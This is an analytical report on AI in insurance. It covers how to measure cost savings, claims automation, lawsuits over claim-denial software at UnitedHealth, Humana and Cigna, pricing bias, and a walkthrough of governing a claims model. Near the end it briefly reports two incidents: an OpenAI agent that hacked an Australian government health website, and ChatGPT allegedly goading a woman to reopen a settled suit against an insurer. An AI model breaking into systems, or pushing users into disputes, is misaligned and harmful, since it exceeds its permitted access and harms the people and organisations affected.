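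Even a change in one insurer's expense ratio can mislead, because the ratio depends on premiums as well as costs. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in premiums and spends $170 million on commissions and other selling costs and $130 million on everything else. Its expense ratio is 30%. If AI cuts the $130 million by 10%, the ratio falls to 28.7%. If the insurer instead raises its prices by 10%, and selling costs rise in proportion, the ratio falls to 28.8% without any gain in efficiency.

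This has been a problem for anyone studying American car insurers. The insurers raised prices steeply after heavy losses, and Bellizia and colleagues report that the insurers' combined ratio improved from 112% in 2022 to 92% in 2025. Progressive, now the largest of them, did better, at about 88%. It may also use technology well, but the BCG consultants attribute its early recovery to raising prices sooner and more decisively than its competitors did.

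Insurers' experience with earlier technology is also a reason to be cautious about savings from AI. McKinsey estimates that this technology raised labour productivity by 14% in property and casualty insurance and by 24% in life insurance. Yet insurers' cost ratios are 10% higher worldwide than in 2005, because spending on IT and compliance, and the difficulty of running new tools on old systems, used up the gains. Telecommunications companies, carmakers and airlines reduced their cost ratios over the same period. McKinsey expects AI to be different because AI can take over work in underwriting, claims and service at the same time, though McKinsey acknowledges that the cost of running it already alarms some companies.

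### What insurers say AI has saved them

The most useful survey comes from AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurance. In November 2025 it questioned about 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that sell and underwrite policies on insurers' behalf). Insurance Journal reported in May 2026 that 49% had seen a small improvement in efficiency (including the expense ratio and automation) and 10% a significant one. The other 41% reported neither. Because AM Best rates or assesses these companies, they had some reason to make themselves look good, so their modest answers are fairly believable.

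The size of a "small improvement" is unclear, perhaps even to the respondents. Only 13% were very confident that their company could measure the return on its AI accurately. More of them had noticed a change in their staff than in their efficiency, with 63% reporting a small improvement in productivity and satisfaction and 11% a significant one. Staff can easily become more productive without making the insurer more efficient. If an underwriter finishes her reports an hour earlier, the insurer's costs stay the same until it handles more policies with the same staff or employs fewer people.

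The survey also suggests why savings have been limited. Better employee productivity was a goal for 68% of respondents, and lower operating costs for 47%. But Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* reported that live use was most common in IT and software development (38%) and administration (27%). Faster programming helps, but programmers account for only a small share of an insurer's spending.

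Moody's, another rating agency, had the same problem in the October 2026 survey that Recamara reported, because most of the insurers and brokers surveyed did not consistently track their returns. The result combines insurers with brokers, which don't pay claims of their own. Two months earlier, Moody's had called the financial benefits of AI modest so far but expected wider adoption to reduce operating costs, according to Mixides (2026) in *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks*.

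KPMG's September 2026 survey suggests that many insurers have used AI where savings are limited. Recamara (2026) reports in *Insurers rate themselves AI leaders but none has rebuilt distribution around it* that spending still focused on back-office savings, and that no insurer surveyed had fully redesigned its sales, distribution or underwriting. McKinsey puts commissions and other costs of winning customers at 10 to 25 cents of each premium dollar, a large part of a typical expense ratio, and back-office software does little to reduce them.

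Results are similar outside insurance. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey of companies in all industries, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

A few insurers may still have made large savings that a survey average hides. McKinsey reports that the cost of signing up new customers fell 20% to 40% at companies that rebuilt the whole process around AI. AI has also improved a great deal since AM Best's survey. A later survey by the research firm Datos found that 17% of respondents were running agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. According to Datos Insights' *AI Implementations in Insurance 2026* (2026), hardly any insurers had such systems a year earlier. Surveys about older tools may therefore underestimate the benefits slow adopters are about to miss, but they can't show that those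 insurers have already fallen behind.

### Which insurers are the laggards?

Insurers' opinions of themselves are a poor way to tell which ones lead in AI and which lag. Almost half of the executives in KPMG's survey put their firm in the top quarter for AI. Unless KPMG surveyed unusually advanced companies, about half of the executives who ranked their firm that highly must be wrong. KPMG's *From experimentation to execution* also describes a separate American survey in which 59% of respondents were confident that their company was a leader.

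Confidence was even higher in a survey by the AI supplier EXL, in which 76% of insurers believed they were ahead of the competition, according to Carrier Management (2026). Datos Insights surveyed North American property and casualty executives in early 2026 and concluded that those who think they are getting an edge are "probably wrong". Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) describes a BlackRock survey of 463 insurance executives in which top executives and the level below them were 22 points apart on how far AI had come.

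EXL did sort companies itself, and its results seem to support the warning, though less strongly than they first appear to. It counted 6% of insurers as leaders and 72% as followers, and found that leaders achieved 37% more cost reduction than laggards where they applied AI to underwriting. But EXL had a little over 300 respondents across several industries, so its leaders probably included fewer than 20 insurers. Also, "37% more" could mean that a laggard saved $1 million and a leader $1.37 million, a difference that would barely change a large insurer's expense ratio. Nor does a larger reduction necessarily mean lower costs, because an insurer that started out wasteful can cut more than an efficient competitor and still be more expensive.

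EXL sells AI services, and most of the other research comes from firms with a similar interest. Accenture, for example, recommends that insurers adopt AI across the whole enterprise, and those that haven't are potential customers for its consulting business. *How Insurers Can Find the Most Value From Their AI Investments* (Howard, 2026) reports Accenture's finding that only 23% of insurers had adopted AI that widely.

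This makes unfavourable results from such firms more credible than favourable ones, though it doesn't make the research wrong. The consultancy Capgemini, for example, describes early gains as incremental in its *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2026*. The software supplier SAS, in *New Economist Impact report finds AI is reshaping insurance*, likewise calls the benefits more incremental than transformational, though executives reported that generative AI made coding 30% to 50% faster.

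### Where the time goes in a claim

AI has a more obvious effect on claims, at least simple ones. Suppose a driver scrapes her car on a gatepost and reports the damage through her insurer's app, answering a few questions and uploading photographs. Software classifies the claim as minor damage to one car, then confirms that her policy was in force and covers the accident. A model trained on past repairs estimates the cost at $1,400. Another model compares the claim with earlier ones for signs of fraud, such as a reused photograph. The amount is below the insurer's $2,000 limit for automatic decisions, so the software approves the claim, subtracts her deductible, and orders the payment.

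The table compares this with an insurer whose staff do the same work. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report and assign the claim | 2 days | Minutes |
| Check the policy | 1 day | Seconds |
| Estimate the damage | 4 days | Minutes |
| Check for fraud | 1 day | Seconds |
| Approve the claim | 1 day | Seconds |
| Transfer the money | 1 day | 1 day |
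| **Total** | **10 days** | **About 1 day** |

Employees might spend only two hours on this claim over ten days. The rest of the time, the claim sits in one employee's queue after another, or the driver waits for an appraiser to visit. Automation mostly removes the queues, so it should help most after a hailstorm, when thousands of customers report damage on the same day.

An insurer can also shorten claims queues without AI, by hiring more claims handlers or no longer sending appraisers to inspect minor damage. A slow adopter with plenty of staff may well pay claims sooner than a competitor that has bought good software but cut too many staff.

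Some delays are beyond the insurer's control. If the driver wants her car repaired, she may wait three weeks for a new door, however quickly the insurer approves the estimate. Claims for serious injuries take even longer, because nobody can settle them fairly until doctors know how well the patient will recover.

This makes it easy for an insurer to exaggerate an improvement using an accurate number. If 60% of its claims are like the gatepost claim and the other 40% take 60 days each, automating the simple claims reduces the median claims cycle time from ten days to one, or by 90%. But the average falls only from 30 days to 24.6, or by 18%.

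### What insurers report about claims

Published results are limited. Bellizia and colleagues write that AI is speeding up claims by automating initial assessment, damage inspection and fraud detection, but their only figure for claims is about cost. Some unnamed insurers report 15% to 25% lower processing costs in the segments they have automated. In underwriting, some commercial insurers report that decisions take 20% to 30% less time.

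Savings on claims processing reduce the loss ratio by less than the percentages might suggest. Suppose an insurer's loss ratio is 68%, made up of 58 points of claims and 10 points of settlement costs. If it automates a third of the settlement work and saves 20% there, its loss ratio falls by about 0.7 points. If the software also overpays claims by 1% on average, that adds almost 0.6 points back.

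Fully automatic settlement is still rare. Datos lists autonomous claims processing among the capabilities "only just entering production", and finds that document summarising already works. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed insurers about generative AI and identified 957 uses. Only 84 were agentic, and most of those were at an early stage, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*. Some chatbots that answer questions about claims are already in service, but while they may save customers a phone call, they don't speed up payment.

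If few insurers settle claims automatically, few can have become much faster than their competitors by doing so. Older kinds of AI, such as models that estimate repairs from photographs, could still have given some a smaller lead. Checking this would require each insurer's claims cycle time, the share of claims it settles without human involvement, its error rate, and the share of closed claims it has to reopen. Accounting rules don't require insurers to publish any of these figures, and insurers that advertise their speed can choose which claims to count.

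Claim speed also means little without the last two numbers. An insurer could settle every claim quickly by paying whatever customers asked for, but its loss ratio would rise. It could also close claims quickly by offering too little, until customers complained and it had to reopen them. A fair measure of speed would run from the first report of a claim to the last payment, and would count wrongly denied claims as errors instead of quick settlements.

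### How to test the warning properly

A convincing study would follow insurers for several years before and after they adopted AI, and compare them with similar insurers that had not. If an adopter's expense ratio fell from 30% to 28% while a similar non-adopter's fell from 31% to 30%, the adopter's extra improvement would be one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both insurers equally, such as a general rise in premiums.

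The method only works if the two insurers would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because well-run insurers with money to spare may adopt AI first and would probably have improved anyway. The researchers would need to match companies by sales channel, size and type of business, and check that their costs had moved together in the years before adoption. They should measure cost per policy as well as the expense ratio, because the ratio can change when premiums do. They should also count everything the insurer spends on AI, including testing and supervision, because a saving in one department could just be a cost moved to another.

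Researchers would also need to know when each insurer began using AI for each kind of work, because "has AI in production" could mean a chatbot in one office or software that settles half of all claims.

An experiment within one insurer would be easier and more reliable. The insurer could randomly assign simple claims to either the software or its staff, then compare how long the claims took, how much it paid, and how many it had to reopen within a year. Because random assignment would make the two groups alike, any difference would probably be due to the software. This wouldn't show whether the whole company had become cheaper to run, but it would test the warning about slow claims. A rating agency could reasonably ask an insurer for such results, and an insurer that says AI has transformed its claims should be able to supply them.

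### The case for waiting

Adopting AI late can be sensible. An insurer that waits may pay less for the same software and get a better model, and it can see which projects failed elsewhere. In AM Best's survey, 53% of respondents called themselves "cautious pacesetters" rather than first movers.

An insurer that waits for AI prices to fall gives up savings in the meantime, which weakens the price argument. Across all industries, companies that measure their returns expect to take 28 months on average to recover the upfront cost of AI, according to research by the broker Gallagher in Risk & Insurance's *Most Companies See AI Benefits, But ROI Timeline Stretches Into 2028*. At that rate, a $10 million project saves about $4.3 million a year, so the price would have to fall by more than 43% for a one-year wait to save money. If recovering the cost takes three years or longer, as Dreff and colleagues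 mentioned, the price would still have to fall by up to a third.

The price of using an AI model may well fall that fast, but the model is only part of the cost. Respondents to AM Best's survey named data readiness, security and privacy, and connecting to old computer systems as their biggest difficulties. Resolving these takes skilled employees months, and those employees' wages are unlikely to fall by a third.

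Learning from other insurers' mistakes is a better reason to wait. Suppose the same $10 million project has a one in four chance of failing completely, and the insurer can find out within a year whether it would fail by watching its competitors. Waiting costs the insurer $3.2 million in expected savings (three-quarters of $4.3 million) but avoids an expected loss of $2.5 million. The price then needs to fall by only about 10% to justify the delay.

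Disappointing AI projects seem to be common. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in a survey of 100 insurance respondents by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, 44% said governance or compliance problems had contributed to AI projects failing or underperforming. A respondent could be thinking of one project out of twenty, so this is not a failure rate. But it suggests that an insurer without good AI governance has more to gain from waiting, provided it uses the time to improve that governance. In the same survey, 52% reported that AI had increased revenue.

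Consultants generally advise against waiting. McKinsey calls delay indefensible and warns that a slow insurer may not notice the gap until it is too wide to close. Bellizia and colleagues argue that companies that invested in data, model governance and talent over the past three to five years now have advantages that are hard to copy quickly.

Whether they are right depends on where the advantage comes from. If it comes from the model, a late adopter can rent the same one, and McKinsey itself notes that nobody has an advantage when every company uses the same models. Datos Insights' *Insurance Leaders Technology Forum Key Takeaways* (2026) describes most insurers as clustered at similar levels of adoption and impact, so late adopters may not be far behind yet. If the advantage comes from clean data and experienced staff, a late adopter cannot acquire those quickly. Datos also found that data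 readiness and the maturity of an insurer's deployment explain most of the variation in results.

An insurer that postpones buying AI software can use the time to correct its claims records, connect its old systems and run small trials, while others pay to find out which products work. An analyst would still count it as slow to adopt AI, although it might need only a few months to catch up. A competitor that has done none of this preparation could need years, even if the two have the same expense ratio today.

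## What goes wrong when an insurer's AI is poorly governed?

An insurer can usually tell when its AI is slow or expensive, but it may take years to find out that the AI has refused claims it should have paid or sold policies too cheaply. Most of the public record on such failures comes from American health insurance, and much of it is allegations that have not yet gone to trial.

### Wrongly denied claims

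A model that wrongly rejects claims makes an insurer look healthier at first. Each refusal lowers the loss ratio, and a customer who doesn't realise the refusal was a mistake may never complain. Three big American health insurers now face class actions over software that allegedly rejected claims wrongly.

Two of the cases concern nH Predict, which forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that UnitedHealth Group bought the tool's owner, naviHealth, for more than $1 billion in May 2020. In November 2023, the families of two deceased customers sued UnitedHealth. Both customers had belonged to its Medicare Advantage plans, which give older Americans government-funded benefits through a private insurer. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the forecasts to decide how much care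 to pay for, and that the tool was wrong about nine times out of ten.

According to Cringely's *the lying machine* (2026), the plaintiffs based that figure on how often patients won their appeals. It is not an error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs in the Humana case allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, and customers appeal 200 of the refusals and win 180 times. At least 180 refusals were wrong, but the insurer learns almost nothing from the appeals about the other 99,800. It could estimate how many of those were wrong by asking doctors who haven't seen the forecasts to review a random sample of a few hundred.

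UnitedHealth disputes the tool's role more than its accuracy. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that nH Predict is a guide for providers and families, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the customer's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). But a forecast is only a guide if employees are free to depart from it. The health news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days forecast, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. That would have left human reviewers little room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient, though more if it applied to an average across many patients.

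Judge John Tunheim let two legal claims against UnitedHealth go ahead. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* indicates that they concern what the insurer told customers about how it decides insurance claims. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. These include internal records on whether the company designed the AI tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

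In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families' lawyers argue that customers paid for a claims review they never received and would not have paid as much had they known. If the court accepts this, damages could depend on premiums as well as on unpaid care. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence, apparently the rule that customers can't sue over prices filed with a regulator.

For Humana, nH Predict was a third-party model that belonged to a competitor. Healthcare Dive reported the allegation that Humana ended payments based on the model's "rigid and unrealistic predictions for recovery" and not doctors' recommendations. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v Humana Inc* lists breach of contract and insurance bad faith among the legal claims. In August 2025 a judge ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to finish Medicare's appeals process first, DistilINFO reported. The opposite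 ruling could have excluded most of the patients who never appealed. Humana is contesting the case. Three former naviHealth employees represented by the plaintiffs' lawyers have handed over documents, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2026).

A lawsuit alleges that Cigna used its PxDx software (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

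PxDx may not be AI in any useful sense, since a table of which diagnoses justify each procedure could do the job its name describes. An insurer can reject claims in bulk with a table as easily as with a neural network, and needs to check the results either way. But if PxDx is only a table, the case is more relevant to automation in general than to AI.

The Cigna plaintiffs have also had trouble showing that the software affected them. The judge accepted that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. In March 2025 he dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, and let part of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recording his departure lists only two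 remaining plaintiffs.

All three cases are approaching class certification, when a judge decides whether a few plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The UnitedHealth dates come from Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and the Humana dates come from the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). For Cigna, both sides requested the first two dates in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial date comes from the earlier schedule.

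| Insurer | Tool | Plaintiffs' class motion due | Insurer's response due | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | nH Predict | 31 December 2026 | 4 March 2027 | Ready around 6 December 2027 |
| Humana | nH Predict | 15 October 2026 | 13 January 2027 | No date yet |
| Cigna | PxDx | 29 October 2026 | 11 January 2027 | 30 November 2027 |

Whether the court certifies a class largely determines how much money is at stake. If Cigna had wrongly refused 300,000 claims averaging $200, a class could seek $60 million, while two patients suing alone might recover a few hundred dollars. Cigna also has to pay for its defence. It has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and faces a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

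NFP reports that a US Senate committee found AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in denials of post-hospital care at the country's largest insurers. The surge does not necessarily mean more mistakes, since the software could also have caught unnecessary care. Someone would have to review the denials to find out.

### Mispriced policies

Dreff and colleagues worry about customers who are rare in a model's training data, because small samples make risk estimates less reliable. Suppose 50 of a motor insurer's past customers drove converted camper vans, and one in ten such drivers makes a claim each year. The insurer should see about five claims a year, but could easily see three or seven by chance. A model that learns from a year with three claims will underestimate the risk by 40%. With 5,000 hatchbacks and the same claim rate, equally ordinary bad luck would throw the estimate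 off by only about 4%.

Competition turns these errors into losses. Suppose a camper van costs $1,000 a year in claims on average, and five insurers estimate the cost at $800, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200. Their average estimate is right, but a driver who compares prices buys from the insurer with the $800 estimate, which then loses an average of $200 a year on that van. With 50 vans it loses $10,000 a year, which hardly matters. If 5,000 owners find the low price on a comparison website, it loses $1 million a year.

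The new customers also bring about 500 claims a year, so an insurer that checks its results by type of vehicle should notice the problem quickly. An insurer that collects $1 billion in premiums and watches only its overall loss ratio could easily miss it, because $1 million adds 0.1 percentage points to that ratio.

Overpricing is harder to discover, because the owners buy elsewhere and the insurer never collects the claims data that would correct the mistake.

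Insurers can also lose money when they know their data is poor. Insurance Europe (2025), the European insurers' trade body, explains that an insurer without enough data has to raise premiums to allow for the uncertainty, which drives away low-risk customers. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $600 a year and half cost $1,000, but it can't tell them apart. It charges everyone $900, which is the average cost of $800 plus a $100 margin. If the low-cost half find this too expensive and leave, the insurer loses $100 a year on each remaining customer. This problem, in which the price attracts or keeps customers on whom the insurer loses money, is called adverse selection. Insurance Europe has an interest in the argument because its members want access to more data, but the mechanism is well established.

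Public examples of insurers losing large sums on badly governed pricing models are hard to find. That may partly be because insurers have little reason to tell investors that a model was to blame for higher claims.

A better-documented example comes from underwriting in Pennsylvania. The car insurer GEICO reviews new customers during their first 60 days, and its AI tool flagged a driver in Philadelphia for closer examination. GEICO asked the driver for more information, found the answer insufficient and cancelled the policy. The state's attorney general investigated and announced a settlement in May 2026, according to Clark Hill (2026). The complaint was that GEICO had cancelled without sufficient notice. Testing the model's accuracy would not have prevented this failure, because the same complaint would have applied even if the tool had been right about the driver.

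### Did insurers overcharge the poorest customers?

Profitable prices can still be unfair. *Algorithmic Bias Under the EU AI Act* (Mahajan, Agarwal and Gupta, 2025) reported that insurers' models overcharged the poorest fifth of customers by 5.8% for life insurance and 7.2% for health insurance. The researchers say they analysed 12.4 million observations from four European insurers between 2019 and 2024. They left characteristics such as sex, disability and neighbourhood deprivation out of the models' training data, then used those characteristics to check the resulting prices.

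The models could still pick up these characteristics through proxies, which are indirect indicators of them. For example, being outside the workforce added €42 to women's premiums, and a combination of urban density and deprivation added €31 in low-income postcodes. Removing the three most important proxies reduced the gap for women by 41%.

To separate the software's effect from that of employees who adjust its prices, the researchers used quotes issued between 10 pm and 6 am, when no employees were working on them. This works only if people who ask for quotes at night are otherwise like those who ask during the day, an assumption the researchers acknowledge.

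The headline figures of 5.8% and 7.2% are much less reliable than they look. The study describes them as excesses over "fair benchmarks" but never defines those benchmarks. The three fairness measures it does define compare groups by their average outcomes, by the ratio of those averages, and by how often the model makes errors. None of these directly shows whether customers pay more than they cost to insure. Neither figure appears in any of the study's tables, including the one it cites for them.

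The sample also looks too small for the coverage the study claims. Each observation is one policy in one month, so a policy held for all six years counts 72 times. Spread evenly over the period, 12.4 million observations represent about 172,000 policies at any time. Yet the study says its slightly enlarged sample captures 48.3% of the EU's life insurance premiums. Both numbers could be right only if the researchers used a small part of the insurers' records. Other researchers can't easily check, because the data is confidential and even an extract requires approval from McKinsey and Moody's.

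Mahajan and colleagues also estimate that correcting unfair pricing models costs insurers less than risking a fine once the chance of detection exceeds about 9%. But they assume fines of up to 7% of turnover, which apply to practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. According to Agent Liability EU, the limit for most other breaches is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With smaller fines, correction would save money only if detection were more likely. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the extra capital that correction would require: up to 4.1% of an insurer's own funds in the abstract, but 0.4% for the recommended method in the discussion.

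Other research makes the basic concern credible but doesn't support those percentages. City St George's' *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers* describes a 2026 study in which one ethnic group received systematically higher quotes, partly because of proxies for ethnicity. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025), an audit of Italian car insurance, found that gender and birthplace influenced prices. In health insurance, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) warns that models trained on old claims may repeat past inequalities or infer a medical condition from information that seems unrelated.

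An insurer may test its pricing software for discrimination and still miss it. The usual audit tests whether a characteristic such as ethnicity still predicts the price after allowing for legitimate factors, and it treats any variation it cannot explain as random noise. But *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) points out that pricing software generally gives the same customer the same price every time. The unexplained variation therefore comes from the audit's failure to reproduce the software's calculation, so the usual margins of error are wrong. In the paper's analysis, the standard formula for finding discrimination through proxies flagged none of the insurers. A rating analyst who sees a clean audit should ask how the insurer did the test.

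For creditors, overcharging has the same awkward feature as wrongly denying claims. It raises profits until customers leave or a regulator intervenes.

### Models that nobody can trace

A pricing or catastrophe model may be accurate when an insurer installs it but become inaccurate later because its input data has changed. Jonathan Rake, who heads Swiss Re's Risk Data Solutions business, described a "black-box conundrum" in September 2026. The term "black box" usually refers to a model whose calculations are too complicated to follow, but Intelligent Insurer's *Insurers face 'black-box conundrum' as risk modelling evolves* reports that Rake was more concerned that data passes through so many connected systems around the model that underwriters can't tell what produced a result.

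He thought the problem was especially bad at insurers that have grown by buying competitors, since each purchase can bring another set of old systems. Suppose such a group insures three warehouses in one industrial park, each for $40 million and each on a different system. One system stores street addresses, another stores postcodes and the third lists the owner's head office. Even if the group's flood model calculates the danger at each address correctly, it doesn't identify the buildings as neighbours. The group buys reinsurance for losses up to $80 million, and a flood then destroys $120 million of property.

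The group has to pay the remaining $40 million itself. Such a failure could affect a rating more suddenly than a claims lawsuit because the whole loss reduces capital immediately. However, the example is hypothetical, and Rake's warning comes from a business that works with insurers on their data, so neither establishes how often such failures happen.

Opacity also makes other failures harder to find. The EU's insurance supervisor notes in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) that the risk of bias rises when people can't readily explain an AI system's outputs. An insurer that can't reconstruct why it refused a claim or charged a price will also struggle to defend that decision in court, even if it was right.

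### Chatbots and agents

Generative AI can make things up. Suppose a customer asks a home insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers a slow leak under the sink. The policy excludes gradual damage, but the chatbot has learned from thousands of documents in which leaks are covered, so it says yes. If 500 customers get the same answer and ten of them later claim $8,000 each, honouring the promise costs the insurer $80,000. To correct the mistake before the claims arrive, the insurer needs a record of what the chatbot told each customer.

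Most documented cases come from other industries. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger, as IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* recounts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* describes a chatbot that invented a company policy, which spread on Hacker News and Reddit before users saw the correction. Public cases from 2025 and 2026 of insurers' chatbots inventing policy terms or leaking customers' data are hard to find. Insurers may have settled some complaints quietly, and EIOPA's survey suggests that they had few AI agents in use that could have caused more serious trouble.

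One insurer reported a loss from generative AI, but the chatbot belonged to another company, so better governance at the insurer could hardly have prevented it. Nippon Life's American business sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to try to reopen a dispute she had already settled with the insurer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Law Week Colorado's *Insurer sues OpenAI over ChatGPT legal advice* reports that Nippon Life wants about $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI calls the complaint meritless.

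AI from outside the company can also attack an insurer's systems. In 2026, an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health website (Mayger and Thomson, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Health Website*, 2026). The website did not belong to an insurer, but health insurers hold similarly sensitive records.

Responsibility becomes less clear when an insurer sells through someone else's chatbot. Insurance Business' *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* raises the question of who answers for a wrong quote that no insurance agent saw. The article also explains why insurers are taking the risk. In a J.D. Power survey, 29% of American home and car insurance customers had used AI for tasks such as researching cover or shopping for a policy. Of those who researched cover, a third chose tools from other companies over their own insurer's.

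### Has any failure threatened a rating?

No publicly known failure of an insurer's own AI appears to have been large enough to threaten its rating. The three class actions over denied claims have produced no damages, and GEICO's settlement began with one customer's complaint.

UnitedHealth could absorb a large legal defeat. It made a net profit of $14.4 billion in 2024 and ended the year with about $93 billion of shareholders' equity. A hypothetical $1 billion settlement would be about 7% of that profit and 1% of the equity.

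A court order to change how an insurer handles claims could matter more than damages because it could reduce earnings for more than one year. The lawsuit against Humana seeks to block its practice as well as win compensation, according to Georgetown Law. If an insurer that pays for 100,000 rehabilitation stays a year had to extend each by three days at $500 a day, its claims would be $150 million a year higher until it could raise premiums or cut benefits.

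The lack of large losses so far is only mildly reassuring, because these failures take a long time to surface. The UnitedHealth lawsuit is three years old and at least a year from trial, and underpricing in malpractice cover can take even longer to show up.

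## What must an insurer do to govern AI well, and who checks?

Good AI governance lets an insurer find its mistakes before customers, courts or the accounts reveal them. The steps are fairly ordinary and are easiest to understand by following one model from purchase to withdrawal.

### One claims model from start to finish

Suppose an American travel insurer receives 40,000 claims a year for cancelled trips. It wants to buy software that reads the claim form and the doctor's letter, then recommends whether to pay.

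The insurer first enters the software in its AI inventory, a list of every AI system it uses. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that run insurance businesses at Lloyd's of London, included an inventory template in its April 2026 toolkit. The LMA (2026) suggests recording each system's owner, supplier, data and last review date, and whether it assists, influences or makes decisions. The insurer needs this list because it won't test systems it has forgotten, and because suppliers sometimes add AI to software it already has.

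The next step is to grade the system's risk, using the toolkit's five yes-or-no questions. Does the system affect what happens to customers? Does it influence underwriting, pricing or claims decisions? Does it use sensitive data? Does it depend on an outside supplier? Is it hard to explain and audit? Two yeses make it medium risk, and three or more make it high risk. The travel software gets five, partly because it uses doctors' letters, which are sensitive.

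The scoring leaves more room for judgement than it seems to. In the toolkit's sample inventory entry, a supplier's assistant that summarises claims documents is graded low risk. It should get one point for coming from a supplier, and probably another because nobody can fully explain why a language model leaves something out of a summary. That would make it medium risk, or high if claims handlers rely on the summaries to decide claims. An insurer that wants to avoid extra checks could easily justify a lower grade.

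The travel insurer then checks its data. It plans to give the supplier five years of claims, but two years ago it began covering cancellations caused by a travelling companion's illness. The software would learn an outdated rule from earlier refusals of such claims. Some claims that customers won on appeal may also still be recorded as refusals, and someone has to correct those records.

To test the software, experienced claims handlers decide 2,000 recent claims without seeing its recommendations. Its recommendations differ from their decisions on 60 claims, so its overall accuracy is 97%. But 24 of the 300 refusals it recommends are wrong, an error rate of 8%. The insurer had set a limit of 3% for wrong refusals before the test, so the software fails. After the supplier improves how the software reads handwritten letters, a second test on 2,000 different claims finds six wrong refusals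 out of 300, or 2%. The software passes, although with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

The head of claims approves the software in writing, with conditions. It may pay claims of up to $1,500 by itself, but it may not refuse any. For high-risk systems the toolkit also suggests independent validation, which here means testing by people whose department doesn't get credit for the savings.

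If the software recommends refusing 15% of 40,000 claims a year, employees have 6,000 refusals to review. At 12 minutes each, that takes 1,200 hours, less than one full-time job. The reviewers need real freedom to disagree with the software, which is partly what the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is about. They may also stop reading carefully after agreeing with it a hundred times in a row. The insurer can test for this by occasionally adding a refusal it knows is wrong.

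Some months later, a chain of clinics starts issuing its letters in a new format, and the software often misses the diagnosis. This is drift, a decline in a model's performance because its inputs have changed. The software now recommends refusing 19% of the month's 3,300 claims, up from 15%, which is far more than chance would explain. Something else could have caused the rise, such as an airline strike that the policy excludes, so someone has to read a sample of the refusals before blaming the software.

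A customer who appeals is entitled to ask why the insurer refused. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) proposes keeping a record of the data used, the guidebook passages the system retrieved, its output, the reason for passing a case to an employee, and any decision by that employee to overrule the system. The proposal concerns underwriting, but a claims appeal needs much the same record, plus the software version.

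Eventually the insurer withdraws the software, perhaps because the supplier closes down. The toolkit recommends planning for this. The travel insurer would have to process about 770 claims a week by hand, which may be impossible if it has let most of its claims handlers go. If it withdraws the software because of an error, it also has to find and reopen the affected claims.

A supervisor, a reinsurer or a rating analyst could ask for evidence at every step:

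| Step | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The full list, to compare with invoices from software suppliers |
| Risk grade | The answers behind a low grade |
| Data checks | Where the records came from, and which ones the insurer corrected or left out |
| Testing | The pass mark, proof that it predates the results, and any failed tests |
| Approval | The signed conditions, and examples of systems the same manager turned down |
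| Review of refusals | How often reviewers overrule the software, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Drift | Monthly results, and what the insurer did after the last alarm |
| Appeals | A full reconstruction of one old refusal, chosen by the outsider |
| Withdrawal | Results of a rehearsal with the software switched off |

An insurer can write a policy the week before an inspection, but it would struggle to produce two years of monthly results that quickly.

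### Which rules are binding?

American insurers answer mainly to state supervisors, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which each state can issue as its own. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to the NAIC (2026). New Jersey adopted it in February 2025.

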